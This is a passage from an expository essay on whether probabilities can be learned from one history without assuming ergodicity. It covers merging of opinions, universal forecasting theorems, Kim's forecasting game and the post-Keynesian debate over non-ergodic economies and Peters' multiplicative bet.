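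Valadier (2011), in *Stationary Stochastic Processes are Mixing of Ergodic Ones*, does interpret them as a feature of the world. He calls μ the "contingency law" and imagines that an ergodic Q is selected according to it, after which the history unfolds according to Q. In his example, each step is a full year of weather, and the Earth could have had two moons or a different speed of rotation if the world had been created differently. He adds that this philosophical reading of the theorem does not seem to appear in earlier literature.

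Contingency is different from doubt, though. An observer who counts the moons has no doubt left about their number and gives the two-moon component probability 0, but it is still true that there could have been two. Evidence from inside a history can therefore settle the weights that represent her doubts, but it has no bearing on Valadier's weights, and it isn't clear that any other evidence does either.

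### Agreement among observers

If probabilities are personal, a subjectivist must still explain why people speak of *the* probability of heads. In *A Subjective Foundation of Objective Probability*, the economists De Castro and Al-Najjar (2009) look for an explanation in what observers with different opinions must agree about. They start from a person's preferences among bets, without assuming that she has a definite probability for every event. They require, roughly, that she be indifferent between a bet on one toss and an average of the same bet over several tosses. It follows that, if she doesn't mind risk, she is also indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if the next toss lands heads and a ticket that pays the long-run frequency of heads in dollars.

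De Castro and Al-Najjar show that everyone who meets this condition evaluates bets in the same way once the long-run frequency is given. People can disagree only about how to weigh the possible frequencies, and some may refuse to assign numerical weights. Some conclusions hold whatever the weights. For example, if a coin has bias p, two tosses match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than 1/2. So everyone who regards the tosses as alike should find a bet on a match at least as good as a bet on a mismatch, even if they have no idea of the bias. De Castro and Al-Najjar suggest that the part of these judgments that everyone shares is what people mean by objective probability.

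The suggestion explains the agreement well, but only among people who already judge the tosses to be similar, and De Castro and Al-Najjar say that this judgement is subjective too. These people can also all be wrong. If a coin strictly alternates, two successive tosses never match, and everyone who treats the order as irrelevant will lose the bet every time.

### Coherence does not require stationary beliefs

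The decomposition theorem applies only to someone whose beliefs are stationary, and coherence does not require stationary beliefs. A person who is confident that a coin will land heads on Tuesdays and tails on Wednesdays can obey every rule of probability. Y. M. Guttmann made this objection in his book *The Concept of Probability in Statistical Physics* (1999). According to van Lith's *Probability in Classical Statistical Mechanics*, Guttmann examined four possible justifications for stationary beliefs and found that all fail, because a subjectivist regards only coherence as binding.

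Van Lith replies that coherence doesn't require exchangeability either, yet people rightly regard de Finetti's theorem as very important. This is a good defence of the decomposition theorem. De Finetti's theorem is valuable because it shows what someone who judges the order irrelevant has committed herself to, and the decomposition theorem does the same for someone who judges the date irrelevant. But the decomposition theorem doesn't help her decide whether she *should* judge the date irrelevant, which is the question that matters for learning from a single history.

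Subjectivists avoid Leeds's objection that a gas could never have acquired an exactly stationary probability. Van Lith notes that degrees of belief also change when a person gets new information or changes her mind, so they can become stationary even though the laws of motion alone could not make them so.

In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz goes further than Guttmann and argues that rational beliefs shouldn't have these symmetries. Suppose the first 20 tosses strictly alternate, starting with heads. Most people would expect heads next, because the sequence looks like a pattern. They would not expect this if the same ten heads and ten tails had come in a jumbled order. Someone with exchangeable beliefs would have to make the same forecast in both cases, so a sensible person's beliefs are not exchangeable.

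The example is convincing against exchangeability, but it doesn't quite work against stationarity. Someone who gives 5 per cent probability to the alternating sequence that starts with heads and 5 per cent to the one that starts with tails can have stationary beliefs, and she will learn the alternation as fast as anyone.

An observer with stationary beliefs cannot learn some patterns that are tied to dates. Suppose she gives probability 0.01 to the hypothesis that a coin lands heads on exactly the prime-numbered tosses. She must then give at least 0.01 to the same sequence shifted by one step, by two steps, and so on. These sequences are all different because the primes never fall into a repeating cycle, so the first 101 would have a total probability above 1. The same argument rules out any other positive probability, so she must give the hypothesis probability 0, and no number of tosses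 will make her believe it.

Schwarz suggests a repair for de Finetti's followers. The observer could set aside part of her belief for a finite list of patterned sequences and have symmetrical beliefs about all other sequences, to which de Finetti's theorem would then apply. She could put the prime pattern on the list only if she thought of it before the tosses began.

### Whether the precondition has gone

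Coherence guarantees some stability even without symmetry. Before the first toss, the observer with the bag gives probability 0.5 to having the 0.7 coin. A head would raise this to 0.7 and a tail would lower it to 0.3, and since she thinks these equally likely, the average is still 0.5. Skyrms argues that anyone who regards her future experiences as genuine learning must expect her future degrees of belief to average out to her current ones in this way. A theorem about such sequences then implies that she should be certain that her opinion on any fixed question will eventually settle, though it may settle on something false, as the dogmatist's does.

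For the subjectivist, an observer can learn from the bag even though it is not ergodic, and she doesn't have to assume that her world as a whole is ergodic. Instead, her prior must meet two weaker conditions. She must treat the date as irrelevant, at least outside some list of exceptions, and she must give some probability to frequencies near those her history will actually have. If she does both, she will be confident of learning. Whether she does learn still depends on her history, and in particular on whether its frequencies have limits. Skyrms accepts this. In his view, people with such beliefs may be sceptical about one another but not about themselves, and there is no answer to a sceptic who refuses to grant anything.

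The precondition seems to have become weaker and to apply now to the observer's beliefs rather than to the process, and she still seems to need reasons for her prior. Such reasons are easier to find in a laboratory. *Learning and Projectibility* describes a stationary environment as the ideal one for projecting past results into the future, and experimenters aim for the same ideal. A chemist who cleans the flask and holds the temperature constant helps make the date of the experiment irrelevant to its result. Nobody has controlled the climate in this way, so a forecaster with stationary beliefs about it has to justify them from what she knows of the physics.

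## The view that forecasting needs less than ergodicity

Most forecasters want to know how the history they are in will continue. The observer who drew the 0.7 coin from the bag needs only that number to bet on her next toss. Other possible histories matter to her only if they help her predict this one. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998), in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*, conclude that "ergodicity itself is not a vital assumption for prediction", since every stationary system is a mixture of ergodic ones and the forecaster always observes just one of them. She may be able to do without stationarity too. The assumptions she does need depend on whether she wants long-run frequencies or a probability for tomorrow, and on how often she can tolerate being wrong.

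### Frequencies without time symmetry

Birkhoff's theorem assumes stationarity, but frequencies can also converge in systems that are not stationary. For example, a London weather record that starts on 1 January is not stationary, because frost is much more likely on day 10 than on day 190. The share of frosty days can still converge over many years.

Gray and Kieffer (1980), in *Asymptotically Mean Stationary Measures*, worked out exactly how much symmetry the convergence of frequencies requires. A system is *asymptotically mean stationary* if, for every event E, the average

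[ Pr(E) + Pr(T⁻¹E) + … + Pr(T⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾E) ] / n

has a limit as n grows. The probabilities themselves may go on changing forever. Kieffer and Rahe (1982), in *The Pointwise Ergodic Theorem for Transformations Whose Orbits Contain or Are Contained…*, restate the main result: the time average of every bounded quantity converges with probability 1 if and only if the system has this property.

One half of the result is easy to prove. If the frequency of E converges in almost every history, then its average over all histories, which is the expression above, converges too. For the other half, write m(E) for the limit of the expression. These limits satisfy the rules of probability, though this takes some work to prove, and m is stationary because a shift changes the average by at most 1/n. By Birkhoff's theorem, the event "the frequency of E converges" has probability 1 under m. This event is persistent,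 and a persistent event has the same probability after any number of shifts, so m and Pr give it the same probability, which is 1.

The strictly alternating coin meets the condition if it always starts with heads. Its probability of heads runs 1, 0, 1, 0, … and never settles, but the average tends to 1/2. A coin whose chance of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.6 over its first thousand tosses and then stays there also meets it. Daniil Ryabko (2019), in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, points out that putting any finite sequence in front of a stationary one doesn't affect its limiting frequencies. A system with a peculiar beginning can therefore meet the condition, which helps anyone studying the universe.

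The condition also still holds after a forecaster learns something new, whereas stationarity usually doesn't. In the crude weather model, a forecaster who learns that today is wet has probabilities of 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475 for rain on the next three days. Her updated probabilities depend on the date, so they aren't stationary, but the frequency of wet days still converges to 0.4 with probability 1.

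If today is wet, though, that 0.4 is not a forecast for tomorrow. *Decomposition of Stationary Processes into Ergodic Components* makes the general point that knowing a system's ergodic component is enough to know its long-run distribution, but not always enough to predict the system.

### Blocks that double in length

A forecaster can also succeed where frequencies do not converge. Suppose a machine always produces the doubling sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. Heads make up exactly a third of the first 1,023 tosses and just over two-thirds of the first 2,047. The frequency of heads never converges, so the machine is not asymptotically mean stationary. Yet every toss can be predicted with certainty, because toss number t lands heads exactly when t has an odd number of binary digits.

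Someone who never suspects this rule can still forecast well. Suppose she only counts how often a toss differs from the one before, and applies Laplace's formula to those switches. After 1,023 tosses she has seen nine switches in 1,022 opportunities, so she gives the next switch a probability of 10/1,024, or about 1 per cent. Toss 1,024 is a switch, so her forecast is off by 99 percentage points. She will be just as wrong at tosses 2,048, 4,096 and so on, but these tosses become so rare that her average error tends to 0. She relies on a frequency that does converge, since the share of switches tends to 0.

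Another observer starts by giving the doubling rule a 1 per cent chance and a fair coin the other 99 per cent. Each toss that fits the rule doubles the odds in its favour. After 31 such tosses the odds are about 22 million to 1, so she is almost certain that toss 32 will be tails, even though the last sixteen tosses were all heads. She never makes a serious error again. An observer with stationary beliefs would have to give the rule zero probability, for the same reason that she would have to give zero probability to heads on the prime-numbered tosses.

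### Merging of opinions

This observer's success is an instance of a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Let Q be the true probability over histories and P the forecaster's own. Suppose that P gives positive probability to every event to which Q does. (Mathematicians say that Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P.) Then, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, explains, the two sets of conditional probabilities merge. With Q-probability 1, the largest value of

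| P(E | first n states) − Q(E | first n states) |

over all events E tends to 0 as n grows. The events may concern the entire future. The theorem doesn't assume that Q is stationary, ergodic or even asymptotically mean stationary.

A rough argument for the theorem uses the ratio of the probability that Q gave to the record so far to the probability that P gave to it. For the observer who put 1 per cent on the doubling rule, this ratio cannot exceed 100, because P includes a hundredth of Q. In general, the theorem's condition guarantees that the ratio settles on a positive number. Once it has nearly settled, further data can hardly change it, which is possible only if P and Q give nearly equal probabilities to whatever comes next.

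The simplest way to meet the condition is to give the truth positive prior weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies this to an old puzzle about induction. If every raven is black and a forecaster gave that hypothesis positive prior weight, her probability that all future ravens will be black tends to 1, even though she has seen only finitely many at any point.

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the condition as agreement on what events are possible. This is a strong condition because the events include ones about the infinite future. Suppose an observer spreads her initial probability evenly over all biases, as Laplace did, and then watches tosses of a fair coin. The event "the frequency of heads tends to exactly 1/2" has true probability 1, but she gives it probability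 0 because an even spread gives zero probability to any single bias. No amount of data will change that. Her opinions about the whole future therefore never merge with the truth, even though her forecast for the next toss converges to 1/2.

*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient, so a weaker condition is not enough to be right about the whole future. *Compatible Measures and Merging* studies a more modest goal, agreement about the near future, which Laplace's observer achieves.

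No prior can meet the condition for every coin, because a prior can give positive weight to at most a countable list of biases, which leaves out almost every number between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also reports a general version of this limit. If one forecaster can merge with every member of some class of systems, then so can a mixture of a countable list drawn from that class. In effect, the forecaster must start with the right list. For a system with only one possible history, such as the doubling machine, she must give that exact history positive probability from the start.

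The forecaster can't check this condition from her data. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) calls it restrictive and notes that, on the usual Bayesian reading, the theorem concerns only a forecaster's beliefs about how her forecasts will compare with someone else's. For someone who believes in a true Q, the theorem gives a guarantee only if this very demanding condition holds.

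### Forecasting any stationary system

If the system is stationary, a forecaster may not need such a list. The information theorist Thomas Cover posed two questions about how far this is true, and *On Sequential Estimation and Prediction for Discrete Time Series* (Morvai and Weiss, 2007) organises its survey of the field around them. Both are about a single method that must work for every stationary ergodic system, even though the forecaster doesn't know which one it is.

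A forecaster who sees more and more of the past before a fixed day can make her forecast for that day converge, with probability 1, to the true probability given the entire past. Donald Ornstein showed this in 1978 for systems with finitely many states, and Morvai later found a simpler method. To use it to forecast tomorrow's weather when today is wet, we go back to the last wet day before today and note what followed it. We then take the whole stretch from that day to today as our pattern, find the previous time the same stretch occurred, and again note what followed. We continue with longer and longer patterns and forecast the average of the outcomes we noted. Each outcome comes from a closer match to the actual past than the one before, so the average converges to the right probability. The method is hopeless in practice because a long pattern may take an enormous time to recur, and Györfi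 and colleagues call algorithms of this kind "terribly unwieldy".

The other question is closer to a real forecaster's position. She starts on day 1 and forecasts each following day as her record grows, and the question is whether her error can tend to 0 with probability 1. David Bailey proved that no method achieves this for every stationary ergodic system. He never published the proof, and Boris Ryabko published only a sketch of a simpler one he found in the 1980s, so Györfi and colleagues wrote out a full version. For any forecasting method, there is a stationary ergodic sequence of zeros and ones for which, with probability at least 1/8, the method's errors keep returning to about 1/4 or more, however long the record.

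The proof constructs a sequence to defeat a given forecasting method. A token moves on an endless ladder. From rung 0 it moves to rung 1, and then to rung 2. From rung 2 or any higher rung, it either climbs one rung or falls back to rung 0, with probability 1/2 each. The forecaster sees only the digit painted on the current rung. Rungs 0 and 1 carry a 0, and the even rungs from 2 upwards carry a 1. The digits on rungs 3, 5, 7 and so on are chosen to make the method fail.

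When the token first reaches rung 10, the true probability that the next digit is 1 is one half if rung 11 carries a 1, and zero if rung 11 carries a 0, because rung 0 also carries a 0. The token has never been on rung 11, so the record gives no information about its digit. If the method is more likely to forecast 1/4 or higher at this point, we paint a 0 on rung 11, and otherwise we paint a 1. Either way, the more likely forecast is wrong by at least 1/4. The token starts on rung 0 with probability 1/4, and the more likely forecast then occurs at least half the time, so an error this large has probability at least 1/8. The same holds for every even rung above rung 10.

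We fix all the digits before the token moves, so nothing reacts to the forecaster. The result is an ordinary stationary ergodic system that is a bad match for her method.

### Being right on average

The time the token takes to reach each new rung of the ladder grows exponentially, as do the lengths of the doubling blocks. The token first reaches rung 10 after roughly a thousand steps and rung 20 after roughly a million, so the errors that the proof shows the forecaster must make become extremely rare. A method could therefore still succeed on average.

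Morvai and Weiss describe one such method. The forecaster takes the most recent block of outcomes, finds its earlier appearances, and uses the fraction that were followed by a 1 as her probability that the next outcome is 1. She uses the longest block that has occurred often enough, and allows longer blocks as the record grows. For every stationary ergodic system with finitely many states, her average error tends to 0 with probability 1. The chance that her error on day n exceeds any given size also tends to 0 as n grows. In systems where the distant past matters less and less in a suitable sense, which include the crude weather model, the error itself tends to 0, not just its average.

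These results do not need ergodicity. Morvai and Weiss assume it, but they remark that this loses no generality, since the forecaster's history always belongs to a single ergodic component.

A similar result holds for a forecaster who must say "wet" or "dry" instead of giving a probability. *A simple randomized algorithm for sequential prediction of ergodic time series* (2008) reports Paul Algoet's theorem that some method has a long-run error rate as low as anyone could achieve by knowing the system's probabilities. In the weather model, the best policy is to predict that tomorrow will be like today. This fails after 30 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry ones, or 24 per cent of the time overall. Algoet's method would reach the same 24 per cent in the long run without any prior information about the model.

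The guarantees all concern the limit, and a forecaster may need a very long history to get close to it. In the version of Morvai and Weiss's method for which they state the theorem, a forecaster who has seen a million binary outcomes may look back only one step, and she would need 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes to look back ten. Another method, by Morvai, forecasts only at selected moments and is eventually accurate at all of them, but for a process as random as a fair coin, the waits between these moments grow at least as fast as a tower of exponents.

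These guarantees are also hard to extend much beyond stationary systems. A forecaster with stationary beliefs can do well on a non-stationary process, as the doubling blocks show. But Boris Ryabko and Daniil Ryabko (2015) show, in *Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary predictor exists is impossible*, that no single method does well on every process that some such forecaster could handle.

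Whether average success is enough depends on the forecaster's purpose. It would be enough for someone who sells umbrellas. But in the ladder example, the large errors come when the system is about to enter a state for the first time, and the forecasts made at those times may matter most to a climate scientist.

### Kim's forecasting game

In *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, Kim (2024) argues for a stricter position, that a learning machine can do without independence but "cannot relax the assumption of identical distribution such as stationarity or ergodicity". Kim's machine is an ideal computer with unlimited time and memory, so better hardware would not remove this requirement.

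The argument assumes that learning produces knowledge, and that knowledge must be true by more than luck. Kim therefore says that a machine learns a probability only if its forecast *equals* the true probability at all but finitely many steps and the machine is sure of this. Such a machine must be well calibrated. For example, if it often forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain, rain must follow 30 per cent of those forecasts in the long run. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster is always certain of being well calibrated, but Kim requires the forecaster to actually be well calibrated, with true probability 1.

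Kim then imagines a game in which the machine names a probability and Nature, a metaphor for whatever process generates the data, wins if the true probability is different. In an example from Oakes (1985), Nature always wins. Whenever the machine forecasts x, the true probability is x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x otherwise. A forecast of 0.3 makes the true probability 0.8, and a forecast of 0.8 makes it 0.2. Kim calls Nature *perverse* if it departs from a given forecast infinitely often, and argues that this is a real possibility whenever the machine must forecast without first observing the true probability. On this account, a machine can learn a probability only if it can observe it directly, as the frequency in a population available to it.

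Most of the disagreement comes from the word "equals". In the theorems on merging and universal prediction, forecast errors shrink towards 0, whereas Kim requires them to be exactly 0 from some point on. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the observer with the bag is almost certain that she holds the 0.7 coin, but her forecast is still slightly below 0.7 and always will be. By Kim's definition she "tolerates error" and has not learned the probability. The same is true of someone who uses Laplace's formula on a single coin with bias 1/√2, which is a stationary and ergodic system. Her forecast is always a rational number and 1/√2 is not, so she is never exactly right. Failing to meet Kim's standard is therefore not evidence that a system lacks ergodicity.

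Kim's requirement of identical distribution is also weaker than it sounds, because it applies only to the steps at which the machine makes a particular forecast. A machine that has found the doubling rule forecasts heads with probability 1 on certain tosses, and the true probability on all of those tosses is 1. So a sequence can meet the requirement without even being asymptotically mean stationary.

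The proof also has a gap. Kim infers that if there is a positive chance of a mismatch at each of infinitely many steps, there is a positive chance of infinitely many mismatches. But if the chances of a mismatch are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the expected total number of mismatches is about 0.64, so with probability 1 there are only finitely many.

The perverse Nature of Oakes's example is plausible where forecasts affect the events they predict. If depositors believe a forecast that a bank is safe, or that it is about to fail, their response can change the bank's chance of failing. The weather does not respond to forecasts, so a meteorologist has much less reason to worry about this.

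Kim's demand for assurance is harder to dismiss. As Daniil Ryabko stresses, stationarity guarantees nothing about how fast frequencies converge. A forecaster may know that her average error will tend to 0 without knowing how large it is now, or whether tomorrow is one of the rare days when she will be badly wrong.

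## The view that economies are not ergodic and cannot be learned this way

Even a forecaster who doesn't assume ergodicity needs the past to be some guide to the future. The American economist Paul Davidson argued for decades that the past is often no guide to the future in economic life. He belonged to the post-Keynesians, who think most economists have misread John Maynard Keynes, and he held that Keynes's theory requires a non-ergodic economy.

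### Davidson's argument

Davidson argues in *Samuelson and the Keynes/Post Keynesian Revolution* that someone who wants to know the probabilities of next decade's profits should take a sample from next decade. Nobody can do this, so economists sample the past instead. In Davidson's view, this is justified only if the economy is ergodic, in which case the future is "the statistical shadow of past and current market data". If the economy is not ergodic, past frequencies give no reliable estimate of future probabilities.

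Davidson argues that Keynes rejected the idea of ergodicity, though Keynes never used the word "ergodic". His evidence is a 1939 review in which Keynes criticised Jan Tinbergen's statistical models because economic data are not homogeneous over time. Davidson infers that the data are non-stationary and therefore non-ergodic.

Economists often distinguish risk, where people can calculate the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they can't. Davidson (1991) argues in *Is Probability Theory Relevant for Uncertainty?* that many important situations involve "true" uncertainty, which no analysis of past data can reduce to risk. He thinks this explains why people want to hold money. A firm that can't calculate whether a new factory will be profitable may keep its cash and wait, and if many firms do so, unemployment can persist.

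In *A Response to John Kay's Essay on the State of Economics* (Institute for New Economic Thinking), Davidson contrasts economics with astronomy. He says astronomers can predict eclipses to within seconds because an ergodic process governs the heavenly bodies, and no government can change the date of an eclipse. But he argues that people create the economic future through their decisions. He adds that the 2007–2009 financial crisis should have been enough to make economists give up the ergodic assumption.

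The crisis is weaker evidence than that. If an ergodic economy had a 2 per cent chance of a crisis each year, independently of other years, about 55 per cent of 30-year records would contain no crisis. Economists who made the mistake of relying on such a short record would be badly surprised by a crisis, even though the economy was ergodic.

### Samuelson's "ergodic hypothesis"

Davidson's main opponent was Paul Samuelson. According to Davidson, Samuelson made ergodicity a requirement for economics to count as a hard science. But in the passage Davidson relies on, from *What Classical and Neoclassical Monetary Theory Really Was* (1968), Samuelson only recalls what he and other theorists believed in the 1930s, including "a belief in unique long-run equilibrium independent of initial conditions". He calls this the "ergodic hypothesis" by analogy with physics. The theorists hoped to keep the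 lasting effects of past accidents out of their models, because such effects take a subject "out of the realm of science into the realm of genuine history".

In Samuelson's example, men and women each spend three-quarters of their money on their own sex's products and a quarter on the other's. Both groups start with $100, and then the women receive another $100. The women's holdings fall from $200 to $175, $162.50 and $156.25, while the men's rise from $100 to $125, $137.50 and $143.75. The gap halves at each step, so both groups end up with $150, whoever received the new money.

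Suppose we follow a single dollar and treat the spending shares as probabilities. In almost every history, the dollar will spend half its time with women, so this example is also ergodic in the mathematicians' sense. But Samuelson's condition, that the starting point stops mattering, is closer to mixing, which the strictly alternating coin lacks even though it is ergodic.

Samuelson also did not require economists to assume ergodicity. He calls his younger self a "jackass", and says in a footnote that in "our more realistic moods" he and his colleagues used models in which past events have permanent effects, because "Spain would never be the same after Columbus". Even in his idealised model, people have a reason to hold cash, because they cannot foresee exactly when payments will fall due, although the payments follow probability laws. The demand for money therefore does not by itself show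 that people face Davidson's kind of uncertainty.

### Non-ergodic, non-stationary or unknown

Davidson conflates several conditions that have different consequences for learning. The bag with two coins is not ergodic, yet the drawn coin's past tosses are a good guide to its future ones. *On an Example of Vienneau's* argues more generally that a single history of such a system looks just like that of an ergodic one. So even if economies are non-ergodic, it doesn't follow that past frequencies mislead.

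Non-stationarity comes closer to what Davidson needs. If wear is making a coin more likely to land heads, its record of 50 per cent heads understates its present chance of heads. He calls non-stationarity sufficient for non-ergodicity, which is true if the definition of "ergodic" includes stationarity. *On an Example of Vienneau's* and Rosser's *Reconsidering ergodicity and fundamental uncertainty* (2015) disagree, saying that a non-stationary series may be ergodic, but they use "ergodic" in a broader sense. If the coin's chance of heads levels off at 0.6 after a thousand independent tosses, every persistent event still has probability 0 or 1, and an observer who keeps counting will arrive at 0.6. On either definition, the drift in the probabilities misleads her during the first thousand tosses.

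Keynes seems to have had something other than non-ergodicity in mind. Olesen (2016), in *Was Paul Davidson right in using the ENE-approach?* ("ENE" stands for "ergodic/non-ergodic"), quotes a passage from *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) in which Keynes considers that some cases may have no probability at all, and that in others the probability may exist but remain unknown. If there are no probabilities, an economy is neither ergodic nor non-ergodic, since both terms presuppose a probability over histories. Carrión Álvarez and Ehnts (2016), in *Samuelson and Davidson on ergodicity*, therefore suggest that post-Keynesians replace "non-ergodic" with Kolmogorov's term "nonstochastic randomness". If the probabilities exist but nobody knows them, the economy may well be ergodic. A new coin, for example, can be an ergodic system even though nobody has yet tossed it to estimate its probability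 of heads.

Davidson also says that in an ergodic world the long-run future is predetermined and no government can change it. But ergodicity fixes only long-run frequencies, and these can depend on what governments do. Suppose a recession follows 10 per cent of years in which the government increases its spending and 30 per cent of other years, and the spending causes the difference. Such an economy can be ergodic, and the government could learn from the economy's records how to make a recession less likely, though not what effect an untried policy would have.

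A process can be learnable even if early accidents have permanent effects. The economist Brian Arthur and his collaborators used urn models to explain how one technology can gain an early lead and keep it. The original urn of this kind, named after George Pólya, starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. If the first ball is red, the chance that the second is red rises to 2/3. The long-run share of red can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the early draws strongly influence it. After any series of draws, the probability that the next ball is red is the same as the one Laplace's formula gives for heads with a coin of unknown bias, so someone who sees only the colours can't tell the urn from such a coin. In almost every history the share of red settles down, and an observer can learn it by counting.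 Each draw changes the odds of the next, and in that sense people's choices do create the future in this model, but past frequencies are still a good guide.

### O'Donnell's criticism

Rod O'Donnell is Davidson's best-known critic within his own school. O'Donnell (2014), in *A critique of the ergodic/nonergodic approach to uncertainty*, objects that on Davidson's account nobody could ever know which kind of world they were in, because ergodicity concerns infinitely long averages and every investor has a finite record. O'Donnell instead attributes uncertainty to the limits of human knowledge and ability, and thinks the assumption Keynes rejected was perfect knowledge. He also accuses Davidson of using two conflicting definitions of ergodicity. O'Donnell (2016), in *Second contribution to the ENE critique*, adds that the way Davidson frames the issue is central to his arguments.

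Davidson replied in 2015 that if O'Donnell were right, astronomers could not know that the solar system is ergodic either, and their successful predictions of eclipses would be "just lucky calls". He also asked why anyone should expect governments to improve an economy that no one can understand. According to Olesen, O'Donnell answered in 2016 that his claim was only about economics.

He could have given a stronger answer. Astronomers predict eclipses by measuring the positions and speeds of the Earth and Moon and applying the laws of motion, not by counting how often eclipses occur. The solar system is also a poor example of ergodicity, since the sizes of its orbits can persist. If anything, eclipses show that people can make excellent predictions about a system that isn't ergodic. A finance minister can likewise have good evidence that a policy works without knowing whether the whole economy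 is ergodic.

O'Donnell's objection applies to economists who assume ergodicity as well as to those who deny it. In a later paper that Olesen quotes, O'Donnell says post-Keynesians must show that "reality is actually nonergodic and not merely assume this". He says they must find this out with certainty, which seems too much to ask, since evidence could make one view more probable without proving it.

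Olesen, who is sympathetic to Davidson, accepts that Davidson may have got the mathematics wrong. He suggests that Davidson really meant that economies do not repeat themselves, and that the debate might never have arisen if Davidson had written "non-repetitiveness" instead. That term describes the worry better, but whether something repeats can depend on which quantity one records.

### A bet that multiplies wealth

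Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, discusses a bet in which a player's entire wealth goes up by 50 per cent if a fair coin lands heads and down by 40 per cent if it lands tails. Each round multiplies her wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, so the ensemble average grows by a factor of

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

or 5 per cent a round. But in a long history about half the tosses are heads. A head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so a typical player loses about 5.1 per cent a round.

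If many players start with $100 each and play 100 rounds, their expected wealth is about $13,150. A player who gets 50 heads and 50 tails ends with 52 cents. A player needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, and about 14 per cent of players get that many. The high average comes from a few enormous fortunes. As the rounds continue, wealth and its time average both tend to 0 in almost every history, while the ensemble average grows without limit.

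Wealth in this bet is therefore not ergodic, but an observer can still learn the odds from one history. She divides the player's wealth after each round by the player's wealth before it, which gives a sequence of 1.5s and 0.6s that records the tosses of a fair coin. By the law of large numbers, the share of 1.5s approaches one half. If she assumes that the rounds are independent, she can then work out that expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, even though the player she is watching is almost ruined.

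Landgrebe and Smith contrast the ensemble average of the bet's growth factor, 1.05, with its time average, which is below 1. This is slightly misleading, because an observer who adds up the growth factors in one long history and divides by the number of rounds also gets 1.05. The figure of 0.949 is a geometric average, found by multiplying the factors and taking a root, and it corresponds to an average change in the logarithm of wealth of about −0.053. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) point out in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* that this change is also ergodic, so its time average converges to its ensemble average with probability 1. The two kinds of average therefore agree for both measures of growth, although they differ for wealth itself.

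Peters argues that economic theory wrongly assumes ergodicity when it evaluates a gamble by an average over possible outcomes, and he recommends maximising the growth rate over time instead. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that standard theory weights the possible outcomes of a choice by their probabilities, and so assumes nothing about what happens over time, since the choice may be made only once. This dispute is about how to choose when one already knows the odds, so it doesn't affect whether one can learn them.

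One of their counterexamples does bear on learning. A process multiplies wealth by 10 in almost every round, but with probability 1 in 10,000 it multiplies wealth by 10 to the power of −200,000. That rare loss makes the long-run growth rate hugely negative. Someone who watched 1,000 rounds would have a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the loss, and would probably conclude that wealth always grows tenfold. Although the growth factors are independent and ergodic, 1,000 rounds are far too few to estimate the growth rate reliably.

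Landgrebe and Smith warn that the simple bet does not generalise to real complex systems. An economist indeed has no guarantee of finding a transformation as convenient as dividing each day's wealth by the previous day's, but she can't tell whether one exists from the fact that the original series is non-ergodic.

### Unit roots and structural breaks

Economists meet the same issue when they study inflation or output. In the simplest model, the value of a series at time t is

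Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where eₜ is a random shock. If φ lies between −1 and 1, the effect of each shock dies away and the series can be stationary. If φ = 1, shocks last forever and the series wanders. Economists then say that it has a *unit root*. The logarithm of wealth in the multiplicative bet has one, with a downward drift, so a unit root alone doesn't prevent anyone from learning the probabilities of the changes.

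In *The unit root problem*, Nasir and Morgan (2018) applied a standard test to British inflation and output growth from 1990 to 2016. The test starts from the hypothesis that a series has a unit root, and rejecting it usually requires a p-value below 0.05. The p-values were 0.34 for inflation and 0.17 for growth, so the hypothesis was not rejected for either series. Nasir and Morgan conclude that both are non-stationary.

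The results don't support so firm a conclusion. Nasir and Morgan report critical values for about 25 observations, roughly one a year. If φ were 0.9, the series could be stationary, but half of each shock would remain after nearly seven years, so 25 years would contain few complete recoveries. A test on so little data can easily fail to reject a unit root that isn't there. When they tested year-to-year changes, they could reject a unit root for growth but not for inflation, where the p-value was 0.61.

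They also argue that a central bank that achieves a positive inflation target necessarily creates a unit root. This seems mistaken, because inflation that keeps returning to 2 per cent can be stationary around that rate even though the price level keeps rising.

Their objection to the usual remedy is stronger. Economists often subtract each value from the next and analyse the changes, which may be stationary even if the levels are not. But a central bank wants to forecast the level of inflation. Suppose inflation has a unit root and changes each year by an independent amount, typically about one percentage point. A forecaster who counts past changes can at best learn their exact probabilities, and even then her forecasts for nine years ahead will typically be wrong by about three points.

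A *structural break*, a lasting change in the process that produces a series, is a more serious obstacle. If growth averages 3 per cent for twenty years and then 1 per cent for the next twenty, the forty-year average of 2 per cent describes neither period. The series can also look as if it has a unit root, because it never returns to its old level. Nasir and Morgan think policy itself can cause such breaks, because people change their behaviour in response to it. Their example is Forward Guidance, the Bank of England's announcements about future interest rates.

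After a single break, an observer who notices it can start estimating frequencies afresh. The system may still be asymptotically mean stationary, but its limiting frequencies are those of the period after the break, so earlier data help little in estimating them. If breaks keep recurring with stable probabilities, the economy as a whole can be ergodic, like the machine that occasionally switches between two coins. But if breaks come about every 25 years, a century of data contains roughly four of them. An economist could then know a good deal about ordinary years but very little about when the next break will come or what it will change.

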